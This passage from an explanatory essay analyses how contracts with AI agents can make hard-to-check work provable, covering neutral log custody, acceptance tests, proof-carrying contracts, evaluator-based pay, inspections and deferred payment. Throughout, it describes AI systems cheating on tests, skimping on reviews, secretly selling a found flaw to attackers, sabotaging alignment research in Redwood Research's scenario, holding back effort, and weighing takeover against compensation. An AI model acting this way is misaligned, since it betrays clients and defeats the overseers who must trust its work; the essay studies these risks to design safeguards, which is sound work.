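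The adverse inference also does not suit cases where the developer is not a party to the contract. If the developer deletes the transcript, the client is blameless and the AI may be too, so it is unfair to hold the loss against either. A tribunal could reasonably hold it against the AI if the AI and the developer share the fee, since both would then gain from the deletion. If they do not share the fee, an inference against the AI would let the developer ruin an honest AI's case by deleting the transcript.

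### Independent custody of logs

The alternative is to keep the records where neither side can change them. The software that runs the AI's tools could send each log entry, as soon as it is made, to a neutral custodian such as a firm that already stores business records. The entries have to come from that software and not from the AI, because the custodian would store false entries along with true ones. A client that controls the software could also leave files out of the log before it reaches the custodian.

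A company that is worried about exposing its source code can send the custodian a cryptographic fingerprint of each log entry instead of the full log. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the text, and changing even one character produces a different code. Each fingerprint can also include the one before it, so nobody can remove an entry from the middle of the log without being detected. In a dispute, the company gives the log to the tribunal, an expert recalculates the fingerprints, and the custodian confirms whether they match the ones it received.

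Fingerprints protect against alteration but not loss, because no one can rebuild a log from them. If the company deletes the log, the custodian can still show that it contained, for example, 48,000 entries, the last made an hour before delivery. The company could then hardly deny that the log had existed, and the tribunal would have firmer grounds for an adverse inference. The AI would be better protected if the custodian held a full copy, encrypted so that only the tribunal could open it. The copy would cost more to store, and the company would have to trust the encryption.

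## Contract terms that make performance easier to prove

A log held by a neutral custodian can show which files the AI opened, but the contract determines whether opening them was enough. Performance is easier to prove if the contract requires the AI to open all 1,000 files than if it requires "a careful review", because the tribunal can count the opened files without first deciding what care meant for this code.

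### Precise and vague terms

Scott and Triantis treat this as a choice about who selects the evidence, and when. Courts seldom observe performance directly, so they rely on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the client wanted. A contract for a ten-pound widget names the proxy in advance, so the court only has to choose between the seller's and the buyer's evidence about the weight. If the contract instead requires "merchantable quality", the proxy is left open, and the two sides first have to argue about whether weight matters.

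Precise terms cost more to write than vague ones but less to enforce, and the parties pay for enforcement only if they have a dispute and don't settle it. Suppose a detailed list of what a code review must include costs $6,000 to negotiate, and litigating the meaning of "reasonable care" costs $50,000. If one review in 20 ends in court, the vague term costs $2,500 on average and is cheaper. If one in five does, it costs $10,000 and the list is cheaper. Even when disputes are rare, the list may be worth its price if it makes skimping much easier to detect.

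Businesses constantly use vague contract terms, according to Scott and Triantis. In a database of 24,965 contracts, 17% contained a promise of "best efforts" and 53% used the word "reasonable". Economists, by contrast, have often assumed that parties avoid terms a court cannot verify. Oliver Hart, a leading theorist of contracts, used one of his own books as an example. His royalties depended on sales because neither he nor Oxford University Press could easily have proved in court that the book met a standard of quality. Scott and Triantis argue that proof is a matter of degree, and that the side that performed can usually find good evidence more cheaply than the other side can invent it.

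That last point is weaker for an AI unless outside software records the tests, because an AI could invent a thousand pages of test notes for a few dollars.

Precise terms work best when they remain an accurate proxy for good work whatever happens after signing. A requirement to open every file is one example, because a thorough review will still include that next month. A list of attacks to test for could be out of date by delivery if somebody discovers a new one during the job, but a duty of reasonable care would cover the new attack. A contract can include both precise terms and a duty of reasonable care.

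Scott and Triantis assume that both sides are equally well informed when they write the contract, but a client buying hard-to-evaluate work knows less than the AI. The AI could propose a list of 400 tests that are easy to run and rarely reveal a problem. The client would agree, the AI would run all 400, and the tribunal would find no breach. To avoid this, the client needs independent advice before signing from someone who knows which tests matter.

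### Acceptance tests

Software contracts often require the client to pay if the software passes an acceptance test that the parties agreed on before the work started. Anyone can reproduce the result, so the parties don't have to argue about quality, but the test can reject good work and accept bad work.

SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test of AI programming, shows that acceptance tests can reject correct work. It contains 500 problems from real software projects, and automated tests decide whether an AI's change to the code fixes each one. Human engineers had screened the problems, so the tests had probably received more scrutiny than most acceptance tests do. In February 2026 OpenAI reported an audit of 138 problems that AI models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions.

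That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set of 500. The share in the whole set is probably lower than 59.4%, because OpenAI audited problems that models found difficult. Still, an AI paid per problem could solve all 500 correctly and lose the fee on 82 of them. The audit also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, so a pass did not always show that a model could solve a similar new problem.

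The opposite mistake is to pass an AI that cheated. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In June 2026 its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. If a developer had promised a client a model that could handle 40-hour tasks, whether the developer was in breach could depend entirely on the scoring rule.

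A contract with an acceptance test has to define cheating. It could prohibit changing the tests, looking up hidden answers, and writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected result. The parties can also check the test before relying on it by running it on solutions known to be correct and others known to be wrong. If the test rejects two of 20 correct solutions, they can fix it before anyone loses a fee.

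Some errors will remain, so each side needs a right of appeal. An AI whose work fails should be able to show an expert that the solution is correct and the test is wrong, and a client should be able to show that a passing solution is a trick. These appeals take fairly little work, because the expert examines only one solution and one test.

### Why effort follows the measure

Tying pay to a test can make the work worse even if the test makes no mistakes. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), a study of workers who divide their attention between several tasks. If an employer pays more for the task it can measure, the worker loses more pay by spending time on the others. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores has a reason to spend less time encouraging curiosity.

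Suppose the client pays the AI $500 for each confirmed flaw, and a common flaw takes one hour to find while a subtle one takes 25. The AI earns $500 an hour from common flaws and $20 an hour from subtle ones, so it looks only for common flaws until it runs out of them. Doubling the payment makes this worse, because the difference grows from $480 an hour to $960. A higher price for subtle flaws would help, but the parties would need a definition of "subtle" that a tribunal could apply.

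Holmström and Milgrom conclude that a flat fee can be better than performance pay when an important part of the job cannot be measured, even if another part can be measured perfectly. They assume that the worker will do a reasonable job without extra pay. Many employees will, but an AI that cares only about its earnings would take the flat fee and skimp on everything.

Another of their remedies is to split the job between two AIs. One could run the 400 named tests for a price per test, while the other searches for subtle flaws for a flat fee. The second AI then loses nothing by ignoring the common flaws. It still has no financial reason to work hard, so the split is useful only if that AI is honest or the client can check its work some other way.

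### Proof-carrying contracts

The methods described so far check work after the AI has done it. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) propose software that enforces the contract while the AI is working. They argue that even if the law imposed duties on an AI, the AI might not care about breaking them, and that compensation can't undo every harm.

Their system uses formal proofs, which are mathematical arguments written so that a program can check every step. A proof can be very hard to find and still easy to check, like the solution to a puzzle. The AI does the hard part and the system only does the checking. It works as follows:

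1. The parties write the contract in a formal language. It contains clauses that must hold at every moment, a goal that triggers payment, and usually a deadline.
2. They inspect the enforcement software, which Ciliberto and colleagues name the Airlock. It isolates the AI, holds the fee in escrow, and lets the AI affect the outside world only through a fixed set of tools, such as one that books hotels.
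3. Each tool comes with a model, a description of everything that might happen when the AI uses it, including errors and partial results.
4. To use a tool, the AI submits a request and a proof that the clauses will hold whatever happens. The Airlock itself works out the statement that the AI has to prove, so the AI cannot substitute an easier one.
5. A small program checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the Airlock carries out the request. Otherwise nothing happens, and the AI receives an error message and can try again.
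6. If the AI proves that it has reached the goal, the Airlock pays it without asking the client. If the deadline passes first, the client gets a refund.

Let C(s) mean that situation s satisfies the clauses, and let D(s, s′) mean that the tool could lead from s to s′. In step 4, for every s that satisfies the clauses and fits what the AI can see, the AI must prove that C(s′) is true for every s′ with D(s, s′), and that at least one such s′ exists. Without the second requirement, a request that the model did not cover would pass automatically, because any claim about all the members of an empty set is true.

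Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate this with a travel agency's AI that arranges a three-night trip for a family. It may commit at most 2,000 euros, send the family's passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. It earns 300 euros once it has booked all three nights and obtained a visa. The AI tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the request fails because the hotel has no rating yet, so no valid proof exists. It asks for a rating and gets a 5, which is too low. An email then tricks it into trying to send the passport to a stranger, and that request also fails, as does its attempt to collect the fee before the visa arrives. The Airlock blocks all of this without having to detect the AI's motives or the trick in the email.

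Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold throughout the contract however the AI behaves, and they have checked the mathematics in Lean, a program for verifying formal proofs. The proof assumes that the models cover everything the tools can do, that the Airlock's records match the world, and that the AI has no other way to act. For example, a record that a hotel confirmed a booking does not show that the hotel is still holding the room. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that the parties list every such assumption before signing and name who will be responsible if it fails. A later dispute would then be about a specific assumption instead of the AI's conduct in general.

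### Clauses that need judgement

A formula can't determine whether a hotel suits a family. For clauses like this, the parties appoint what Ciliberto and colleagues call an expert, which can be a person or a particular AI model with a fixed prompt. The expert's verdict counts as the truth under the contract. The Airlock records the verdict, so an AI that gets a rating of 5 cannot keep asking until it gets an 8.

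The proof then shows that the expert gave the hotel at least 7, but not that the hotel is good. Ciliberto and colleagues note that a hotel could write its description to win a favourable rating. They recommend testing the expert on borderline and deliberately misleading cases, and fixing in advance what evidence it will see.

"The review was careful" would be a clause of this kind. The Airlock could guarantee that the chosen evaluator had approved the review and that the AI had not tampered with the verdict, but this would not make the evaluator more accurate. If the evaluator missed the same problems as the reviewer, the Airlock would pay for a deficient review, and neither side could claim that the other had broken the contract.

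The parties can also make mistakes in the clauses that need no judgement. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but does not require their dates to match, so an AI could meet every clause and still produce a useless trip. They suggest that other AIs could search a draft for such flaws before the parties sign. Ciliberto and colleagues have not tested how well this would work, or how often AIs could find the necessary proofs in time and at a reasonable cost.

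### What a formal proof settles

Formal proof fits most naturally in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Only some had formal proofs in Lean, and OpenAI warned that results without them could contain errors.

Suppose a client commissioned two of these manuscripts, one with a Lean proof and one without. A tribunal could check the first by running Lean, and two tribunals that did so would get the same answer. The second would need expert readers. An AI would therefore find it much easier to prove its performance if it had delivered the first.

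Lean verifies the theorem as written in Lean's language, and that version may differ from what the client wanted. If the theorem rests on two assumptions that contradict each other, any conclusion follows, and Lean will accept a proof even though the theorem is worthless. A mathematician therefore has to compare the formal statement, and any new definitions it uses, with the client's question. This is usually much easier than checking the whole argument, and the parties can do it before they sign. Lean also doesn't check whether the result is new or important.

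Formal proof also does not help when the AI fails. If the AI reports after a month that it could not find a proof, the client cannot tell from that alone whether it tried. The client can agree to pay only for success, but the AI then bears the risk that the theorem is false or too hard, so it would charge more or refuse the job.

The same approach applies to some code. Ciliberto and colleagues build on proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in a 1997 paper. A program comes with a proof of safety, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. A company could buy a proof that its payment software never reads memory it should not. Such a proof rules out a whole class of flaws, including ones no reviewer would have thought to look for. But the company needs a formal definition of "safe". For memory errors, that definition is fairly standard. For a password-reset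 page, somebody would have to define who may reset which password under what conditions, and a mistake in that definition could itself be a flaw that the proof would not catch.

### Paying according to an evaluator's score

When the parties cannot write down a formal goal, they can still tie the fee to an evaluator's score. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) studies this for companies that sell AI-written text. Customers usually pay by the amount of text and cannot see which model wrote it. A healthcare provider that pays for the best model to summarize medical notes might get some summaries from a cheaper one, and could easily mistake the poor summaries for bad luck.

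Saig and colleagues propose that the customer pay according to an automated evaluator's score. If the score is a simple pass or fail, the smallest payment for a pass that makes the better model worthwhile is

saving from using the cheaper model ÷ (1 − probability that poor work passes − probability that good work fails).

In the earlier worked example, skimping saves the AI $30,000. The strong reviewer passes 10% of skimped reviews and fails 10% of careful ones, so the payment has to be at least $37,500. With the weak reviewer, it has to be at least $200,000, the same as the earlier stake, and the client would again pay more on average than the review is worth. A higher payment can make up for a poor evaluator, but only if the work is still worth the price.

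The client only needs to know an upper limit on what the AI could save by cheating, not the AI's exact costs. Clients often won't know more than that about an AI's computing costs.

### Paying for a second opinion

A good evaluator costs money, so the client also has to decide when to use one. *Clause for Concern* (Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues) adds this decision to the standard model. The client first commits to a contract. The AI then privately chooses how much effort to put in and delivers the work, and the client sees a free but rough signal of its quality, such as whether a program compiles. The contract states which signals lead the client to pay for a closer inspection, for example by a skilled programmer, and what the AI earns after each result.

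Sometimes inspection costs too much for the deal to be worthwhile. In one example, the work costs 1 to do and is worth 2 to the client, so the parties could share a gain of 1. The free signal gives no information about effort, and an inspection costs 1. The client gains nothing, because it must either spend the whole gain on the inspection or get no effort.

Their main result is that finding the best contract is NP-hard in general but easy when the AI has only a few levels of effort to choose from. NP-hard means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The client may have to compare a huge number of combinations of signals to inspect. The second case is easy because with n levels the client never needs to inspect after more than n − 1 of the possible signals. If the AI can only be careful or skimp, one signal is enough.

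Garbuz and colleagues also found that, with random inspection, there is usually no best contract. Suppose the strong reviewer charges $20,000 for a second opinion. The client inspects some reviews at random and pays a bonus only if an inspected review passes. The AI also receives a fixed $6,250, so its pay for careful work just covers the $40,000 cost of that work. The figures in the table are in thousands of dollars.

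| Share of reviews inspected | Bonus needed to prevent skimping | Average cost of inspection | Client's average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37.5 | 20 | 60 |
| One in 10 | 375 | 2 | 42 |
| One in 100 | 3,750 | 0.2 | 40.2 |

The client can always save a little more by inspecting less often and promising a larger bonus. In the last row, a careful AI would be paid properly only if it won a $3.75 million bonus, which would happen in fewer than one job in 100. Few clients could afford that bonus, and most sellers would reject those odds.

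Garbuz and colleagues show that either of two restrictions is enough for a best contract to exist again. The first is that an inspection can never increase the payment. In the example, the client would then do best to offer $43,750, inspect six reviews in seven, and pay nothing when the reviewer condemns the work. Its average total cost would be about $57,100, slightly less than the $60,000 it pays if it inspects everything. The second restriction is that the client does not promise how often it will inspect, so it inspects only when that costs it no more than paying the fee without an inspection. In Garbuz and colleagues' own example, the savings are also small, at about 3% under the first restriction and 4% under the second.

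### The code review contract, rewritten

The software company and the AI can now replace "review our code" with terms that say how each promise would be proved.

| Term | What settles a dispute | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Open all 1,000 files and run a named scanner on each | The custodian's log | Whether the AI thought about what it read |
| Supply a working demonstration of every reported flaw | Running the demonstration again | Whether there are other flaws |
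| Find at least six of ten flaws planted by a neutral engineer | The engineer's sealed list | Whether the AI left out a real flaw on purpose |
| Prove that the payment software has no memory errors | A proof checker | Every other kind of flaw |
| Report truthfully what it skipped | Comparing the report with the log | Whether it believed its own estimate of what remains |
| Use reasonable care in everything else | The tribunal, with the burden of proof on the company | Most of the original difficulty |

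The company puts $45,000 in escrow. The AI collects it without the company's approval once it has met the first four terms. If the AI finds five or fewer planted flaws but meets the other terms, the company pays the strong reviewer $20,000 for a second opinion, and the reviewer's verdict determines the fee.

Under the error rates used earlier for planted flaws, a careful AI fails that test about 3% of the time. The reviewer wrongly rules against it in one in ten of those cases, so a careful AI loses its fee about once in 300 jobs. A skimping AI collects the fee about 14% of the time, either by passing the test by luck or by getting past the reviewer, so its expected payment is about $6,400 for work that cost it $10,000. If the AI is careful, the company pays for a second opinion in 3% of jobs, at an average cost of about $650 a job. These figures assume that the AI cannot recognise the planted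 flaws, and that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the mistakes that made the AI fail the test.

This contract largely solves the fee dispute. The company cannot withhold the fee by calling the review superficial, and the AI does not have to sue. If the company still thinks the work was careless, it has to sue for a refund and prove the carelessness.

The contract also limits the harm from tying payment to a measure. The AI does not know which flaws are planted, so the only way to find six of them is to search for flaws in general. If it were paid just for opening files and running a scanner, it would have no reason to do more. Once it has found a few dozen flaws, it could reasonably guess that they include enough planted ones and stop. The company can make stopping early riskier by raising the pass mark, but then more AIs that searched carefully would also fail.

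These terms only partly resolve the break-in dispute. If the thirteenth flaw is a memory error in the payment software, one of the assumptions behind the proof was wrong, and the contract specifies who is responsible. If the flaw is in the password-reset code, the log shows that the AI opened the file and ran the scanner, and the engineer's list shows that it found eight of the ten planted flaws. The company can then rely only on the promise of reasonable care, and must persuade a tribunal that a careful reviewer would have examined that code more closely, even though the log and the list are evidence against that claim.

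The same evidence would protect an AI that found the thirteenth flaw and sold it to the attackers. Such an AI could meet the first four terms, collect its fee months before the break-in, and keep the flaw out of its drafts and test logs by not testing it until the job was over.

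## Paying later, when the work can be checked

An AI that sells the thirteenth flaw to attackers can keep its whole fee because the company pays before anyone can discover the omission. The company could instead hold back part of the fee until someone can check the review properly. This is deferred verification, which means judging work later, when there are better ways to check it. Builders already accept a simple form of it. An owner often keeps about 5% of the price for a year or so after the builder finishes, and releases it once the builder has fixed any defects.

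For some work, such as the wheat forecast, time is enough. A code review also needs better tools.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes to wait for such tools. The paper is about AIs that secretly pursue their own goals but are still too weak to seize power. In its opening story, set in 2028, an AI does nearly all of a laboratory's software engineering. It sabotages alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, because nobody there can easily tell good research from bad. The laboratory never finds out, and a more capable successor takes over.

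Under the proposal, the laboratory would have offered the first AI a donation to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay invested in escrow until society was stable and investigators had tools that could reveal the first AI's motives. The investigators would then use saved records to find out whether it had sabotaged its work or held back useful ideas. Because the foundation would hold the money, the AI would mainly have to trust the trustees rather than the laboratory. Redwood Research admits that binding the trustees to this duty could be hard, since no legal system was designed for it.

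### What a client can verify at once

A developer might want three things from a possibly misaligned AI: evidence that it is misaligned, useful work, and a promise not to rebel. The developer can often verify the evidence at once, so there is no need to defer payment for it. If the AI points to a hidden weakness that it left in the laboratory's software, an engineer can check for it. If the AI's score on a difficult test jumps after the developer offers to pay, the AI was probably holding back before.

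Even this kind of evidence can be ambiguous. Suppose the AI reveals a secret phrase that makes other copies of itself misbehave. An engineer can confirm that the phrase works, but not that the copies had planned to use it. The AI may have invented the trick to get paid. Paying for confessions could also encourage the behaviour that the developer wants to uncover. Transformer points out that an AI offered $5,000 for each piece of evidence of its past scheming might scheme and save the evidence to collect the money.

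Alignment research can usually be checked only in retrospect. A plan for making a future AI safe can look sound for years and still be wrong. A promise not to rebel is also hard to check, because an AI that reveals one hidden weakness may still be hiding another.

Redwood Research thinks the main obstacle to these deals is making human promises believable. When work is hard to evaluate, making the AI's promises believable may be just as serious an obstacle, because the AI cannot credibly promise to do good work if the client has no way to find out whether it did.

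One reply is that the AI only has to think the client might be able to check its work. If it doesn't know which tasks the client can judge, it has to do all of them well or risk being caught on some. The client can also use the cases it catches to train the AI not to hold back. The weakness of this reply is that the AI has to know enough about AI research to recognise a fake offer before it can believe a real one. An AI that knows this much probably also knows which work people can check.

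### What the payment is for

Researchers have considered several ways to decide how much such an AI should earn.

Pay for labour, whether a wage or a price per job, suits ordinary work. But the most valuable thing an untrustworthy AI can provide may be a single sentence, such as "I left a flaw out of the report", which takes no labour.

Pay for results gives the AI a share of the value its work turns out to have, measured against what would have happened without it. Suppose the AI reports a flaw that would have led to a $1 million break-in, and the contract gives it 10% of the value. It earns $100,000 if nobody else would have found the flaw, but little or nothing if the company's own engineers would have found it the next day. A tribunal would have to decide which would have happened.

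If the parties negotiate the pay beforehand, the tribunal only has to decide whether the AI did the work. But negotiating can be dangerous for an AI with something to hide, because asking how much it would be paid to confess suggests that it has something to confess.

A "no regret" promise covers help that nobody negotiated. The developer promises that any AI that takes a risk or gives something up to help the developer will later be paid enough not to regret it, plus a margin for the chance that the promise fails. The AI can then come forward without bargaining first. But the payment depends on what the AI wants. An AI that would have been willing to destroy humanity to reach its goals needs a larger payment than one with moral objections to hurting people, so the rule rewards worse preferences, and an AI might pretend to have them.

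Negotiated pay is the natural choice for a code review, with part of the fee due on delivery and part after the later check.

### A worked example

The figures in this illustration are invented and in thousands of dollars. As before, a careful review costs the AI 40 and a skimped one costs it 10, so honest work costs 30 more. The client holds back a payment, P, which the AI receives if its review passes a later check. There is a 40% chance that the check takes place and the client keeps its promise. Otherwise, the AI receives nothing more. The check passes 95% of good work and 5% of bad work.

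A careful AI can expect to receive 0.4 × 0.95 × P, or 0.38P. An AI that skimps can expect 0.4 × 0.05 × P, or 0.02P. Careful work pays at least as well if

0.38P − 0.02P ≥ 30, which means P ≥ 30 ÷ 0.36, or about 83.

If the later check and the payment were certain, the client would have to hold back only 33. The weak reviewer from the earlier example, who is available today, would require a stake of 200. A 40% chance of a good check later therefore gives the AI a stronger incentive than a certain but weak check now. The weak reviewer would be the better choice only if that chance fell below about 17%.

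The AI also has to cover its costs. If P is 83, a careful AI expects to receive about 32 later, so it needs about 8 on delivery to break even. If the client agrees that the chance of payment is 40%, the client expects to pay 40 in total for a review it values at 120.

Distrust makes the deal more expensive for a trustworthy client. Suppose the client knows it will check the work and pay, but the AI thinks there is only a 40% chance of this. The client must still promise 83, and it will pay this to 95% of careful AIs, so its average cost is about 87. If the AI puts the chance below about 28%, the cost exceeds 120 and the two do not trade, even though both would have gained.

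Each row of the next table changes one assumption in the illustration.

| Assumption | Smallest held-back payment |
|---|---|
| As above | 83 |
| The AI is paid after five years and discounts future money by 10% a year | 134 |
| The later judge fails 30% of good work instead of 5% | 115 |
| The records survive only half the time | 167 |

### Distant promises

Discounting future money means valuing it less than the same sum today. An AI that discounts at 10% a year would value $110 next year as much as $100 now. At that rate, a payment held back for five years has to be 61% larger to have the same effect. Escrow can cover part of the increase, because the money earns interest. At 4% a year, a deposit of about $110 grows to $134 in five years.

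An AI that discounted future payment by 40% a year would need to be paid about 450 after five years, and no sensible client would offer that for this review. Redwood Research accepts that delayed judgment does not work for an AI that strongly prefers to use its resources now, but expects other AIs to prefer leaving the money invested.

The AI may also doubt that the money will ever arrive. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* proposes to pay "post-singularity", after rapid AI progress has transformed society, when it will be extremely easy to check what the AI did and to reward it. The proposal defines that period as one in which people have solved alignment and become rich enough for checking to be easy, so checking will be easy then by definition. It is much less certain whether such a time will come, and whether it will come within ten years or a hundred.

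The proposal suggests that people might pay because many of those who made the promise might still be alive, the cost would be trivial to a very rich society, and breaking the promise would be wrong. It also concedes that people who no longer need the AI may not want to spend resources on whatever strange thing it values. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), an article published by the research organisation Forethought, adds that developers control nearly all the information an AI sees. Putting the money in escrow helps if a client changes its mind, but not if the AI suspects that the escrow account is made up. Clients could build a record for later AIs to examine by paying promptly for work that can be checked immediately.

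### AIs that want more than the fee

The worked example assumes that the AI skimps to save money. An AI that wants to take control, or wants a successor to do so, might do bad alignment research even if good research cost it nothing. *Let’s compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* expresses this AI's choice as a formula. It cooperates if

value of compensation × chance that humans stay in control > (value of AI takeover − value of compensation) × chance that its bad work makes humans lose control.

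Suppose the AI values the compensation at 10 and a takeover at 100, and thinks humans have a 70% chance of staying in control. The left side is 7. If its bad work would raise the chance of a takeover by 5 percentage points, the right side is 4.5 and it cooperates. At 10 points, the right side is 9 and it does not. The offer therefore works least well on the AIs whose work matters most, which are the ones the developer most needs good work from.

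The formula also assumes that the AI is certain it will be compensated if humans stay in control. If it saw only a 40% chance of being paid, it would value the compensation at 4. The left side would fall to 2.8 and the right side would rise to 4.8, so even the first AI would do bad work.

Developers already train AIs by rewarding good behaviour, but they can reward only what they can detect during training. A developer can also promise to pay for behaviour that it will detect only years later. Training is a poor way to obtain confessions too, because an AI rewarded for admitting that it was misaligned would learn to say so whether or not it was true.

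*Risk-Averse AIs* argues that developers should train AIs to be risk-averse, meaning that they prefer a modest sum with a higher probability to a fortune with a lower one. Its main example is an AI whose satisfaction from w dollars is 1 − e^(−0.01w). However much the AI owns, its satisfaction never exceeds 1. If a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, its value to the AI is therefore about 0.5. Suppose that good alignment research would remove any chance of rebelling, and that the AI thinks it is 51% likely to be paid x dollars for it. The AI does the research if

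0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5.

This holds when x is at least about $394, or about $633 if payment comes five years later and the AI discounts at 10% a year. A risk-neutral AI, which cares only about the average outcome, would demand most of the universe's resources in the same position.

The small sums depend on successful training, which isn't guaranteed, and on the AI giving up only a chance of power. In the code review, the AI has to spend an extra $30,000 of its own money for an uncertain reward. An AI this cautious would refuse however large the reward was, because the certain loss would matter much more to it than the possible gain. The client would have to supply the computing power or pay the computing bill at delivery.

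### Using the work before anyone has checked it

Deferred verification determines how much the AI earns, but the company has to decide on the day of delivery whether to release its software. If the later check shows that the review was bad, the company keeps the $83,000 it held back, but it does not regain the customers it lost in a break-in three years before the check.

The harm bad work causes is probably a greater risk than paying for it. If a skimped review makes a $2 million break-in 10 percentage points more likely, the expected harm is $200,000, more than twice the held-back payment. A laboratory that relied on sabotaged alignment research could lose much more, including its ability to carry out the check. A later judgment would not deter an AI that expected its sabotage to succeed on that scale.

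The client can limit this risk by relying on unchecked work only where mistakes would do little harm. The company might release the software but keep customers' payment details on an older system that other reviewers have examined. A laboratory could buy one month of good research from a suspect AI, train a different AI on the parts it could verify, and then stop using the first. The suspect AI would probably charge more for work used to train its replacement.

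The size of the held-back payment still affects how often clients receive bad work. If exactly $83,000 is held back, a careful AI that deliberately left out one flaw would lose $30,000 on average, assuming the later check was as likely to catch this as ordinary skimping. An attacker could outbid that with a $31,000 bribe. A company that fears bribery should hold back much more than the amount needed to discourage skimping.

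### Judging old work with new tools

A judge who checks the review in ten years may know that attackers used the thirteenth flaw and may have software that finds it in seconds. The flaw will look obvious, and the judge may conclude that any careful reviewer would have found it. People tend to overestimate how predictable an event was once they know it happened.

If this leads the judge to fail 30% of good work, the held-back payment has to rise from 83 to 115, as the table shows, and honest AIs lose their money more often. The contract can reduce the problem by fixing the standard at the date of delivery, as the official comments to the UNIDROIT Principles do for average quality. It can also bar the parties from telling the judge whether a break-in occurred.

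Better tools could make the old standard easier to apply. If the parties saved copies of several AI systems available at delivery, the judge could run each one on the original code a hundred times with the same computing budget. If the systems found the thirteenth flaw in 90 of every 100 runs, missing it would be evidence of skimping, but if they found it in only four, a careful AI could easily have missed it. This test would be too expensive for most contracts today, but it may be cheap by the time the work is checked.

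Checking the work later requires the original code, the report, the logs and the saved models. A neutral custodian can keep them, but firms close and file formats become unreadable. If half the records are lost, the chance of a check halves and the necessary payment doubles.

The contract should therefore state who gets the held-back money if the records are gone. The simplest rule, as with missing logs, is to decide against whichever side was keeping them. If a neutral third party was keeping them, the two sides could split the money.

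### Limitation periods

A limitation period is the time a claimant has to start a lawsuit. Once it has expired, the defendant can usually defeat the claim, however strong it is. In England, the period is six years for an ordinary contract and twelve for one made as a deed, a more formal document. New York also allows six years for most contracts.

The time limit for suing normally starts on the day of the breach, whether or not the client knows about it. For the code review, that would be the day of delivery at the latest. If a new tool shows in year eight that the AI skimped on the work, the company is too late to sue.

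These rules partly reflect the idea that evidence gets worse with age, as witnesses forget and people throw away papers. Deferred verification assumes instead that an expert will be able to learn more from the same records in ten years than today.

Some limitation periods start only when the claimant discovers the problem or should have discovered it. The UNIDROIT Principles give a claimant three years from that point, but no more than ten years from the time the claim arose. California courts have applied a discovery rule to some secret breaches of contract that the claimant could not reasonably have noticed earlier.

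English law makes an exception for concealment. Under the Limitation Act 1980, if the defendant deliberately hid a relevant fact, the period starts when the claimant discovers it or could have done so with reasonable diligence. A deliberate breach counts as concealment if the claimant is unlikely to discover it for some time. If these rules applied to AI parties, an AI that sold the thirteenth flaw could still face a claim in year eight, while one that honestly overlooked it could not. But the company would have to prove that the breach was deliberate, which is the hardest thing to prove about an AI.

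Parties have limited freedom to change limitation periods in advance. The UNIDROIT Principles let them extend the ten-year maximum to no more than fifteen years. In Deutsche Bank v. Flagstar (2018), New York's highest court refused to enforce a clause in a mortgage loan sale contract meant to delay the start of the period until the buyer had discovered the breach or received notice of it and other conditions were met.

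Holding back payment avoids much of the difficulty, because the company does not have to sue for money it never paid. The AI's claim to the held-back sum arises only when the sum falls due, so the time limit for that claim starts after the later check. A company that learns in year eight that its AI skimped can therefore keep the $83,000 held in escrow. But unless an exception applies, it cannot recover what it paid on delivery or what it lost in the break-in.
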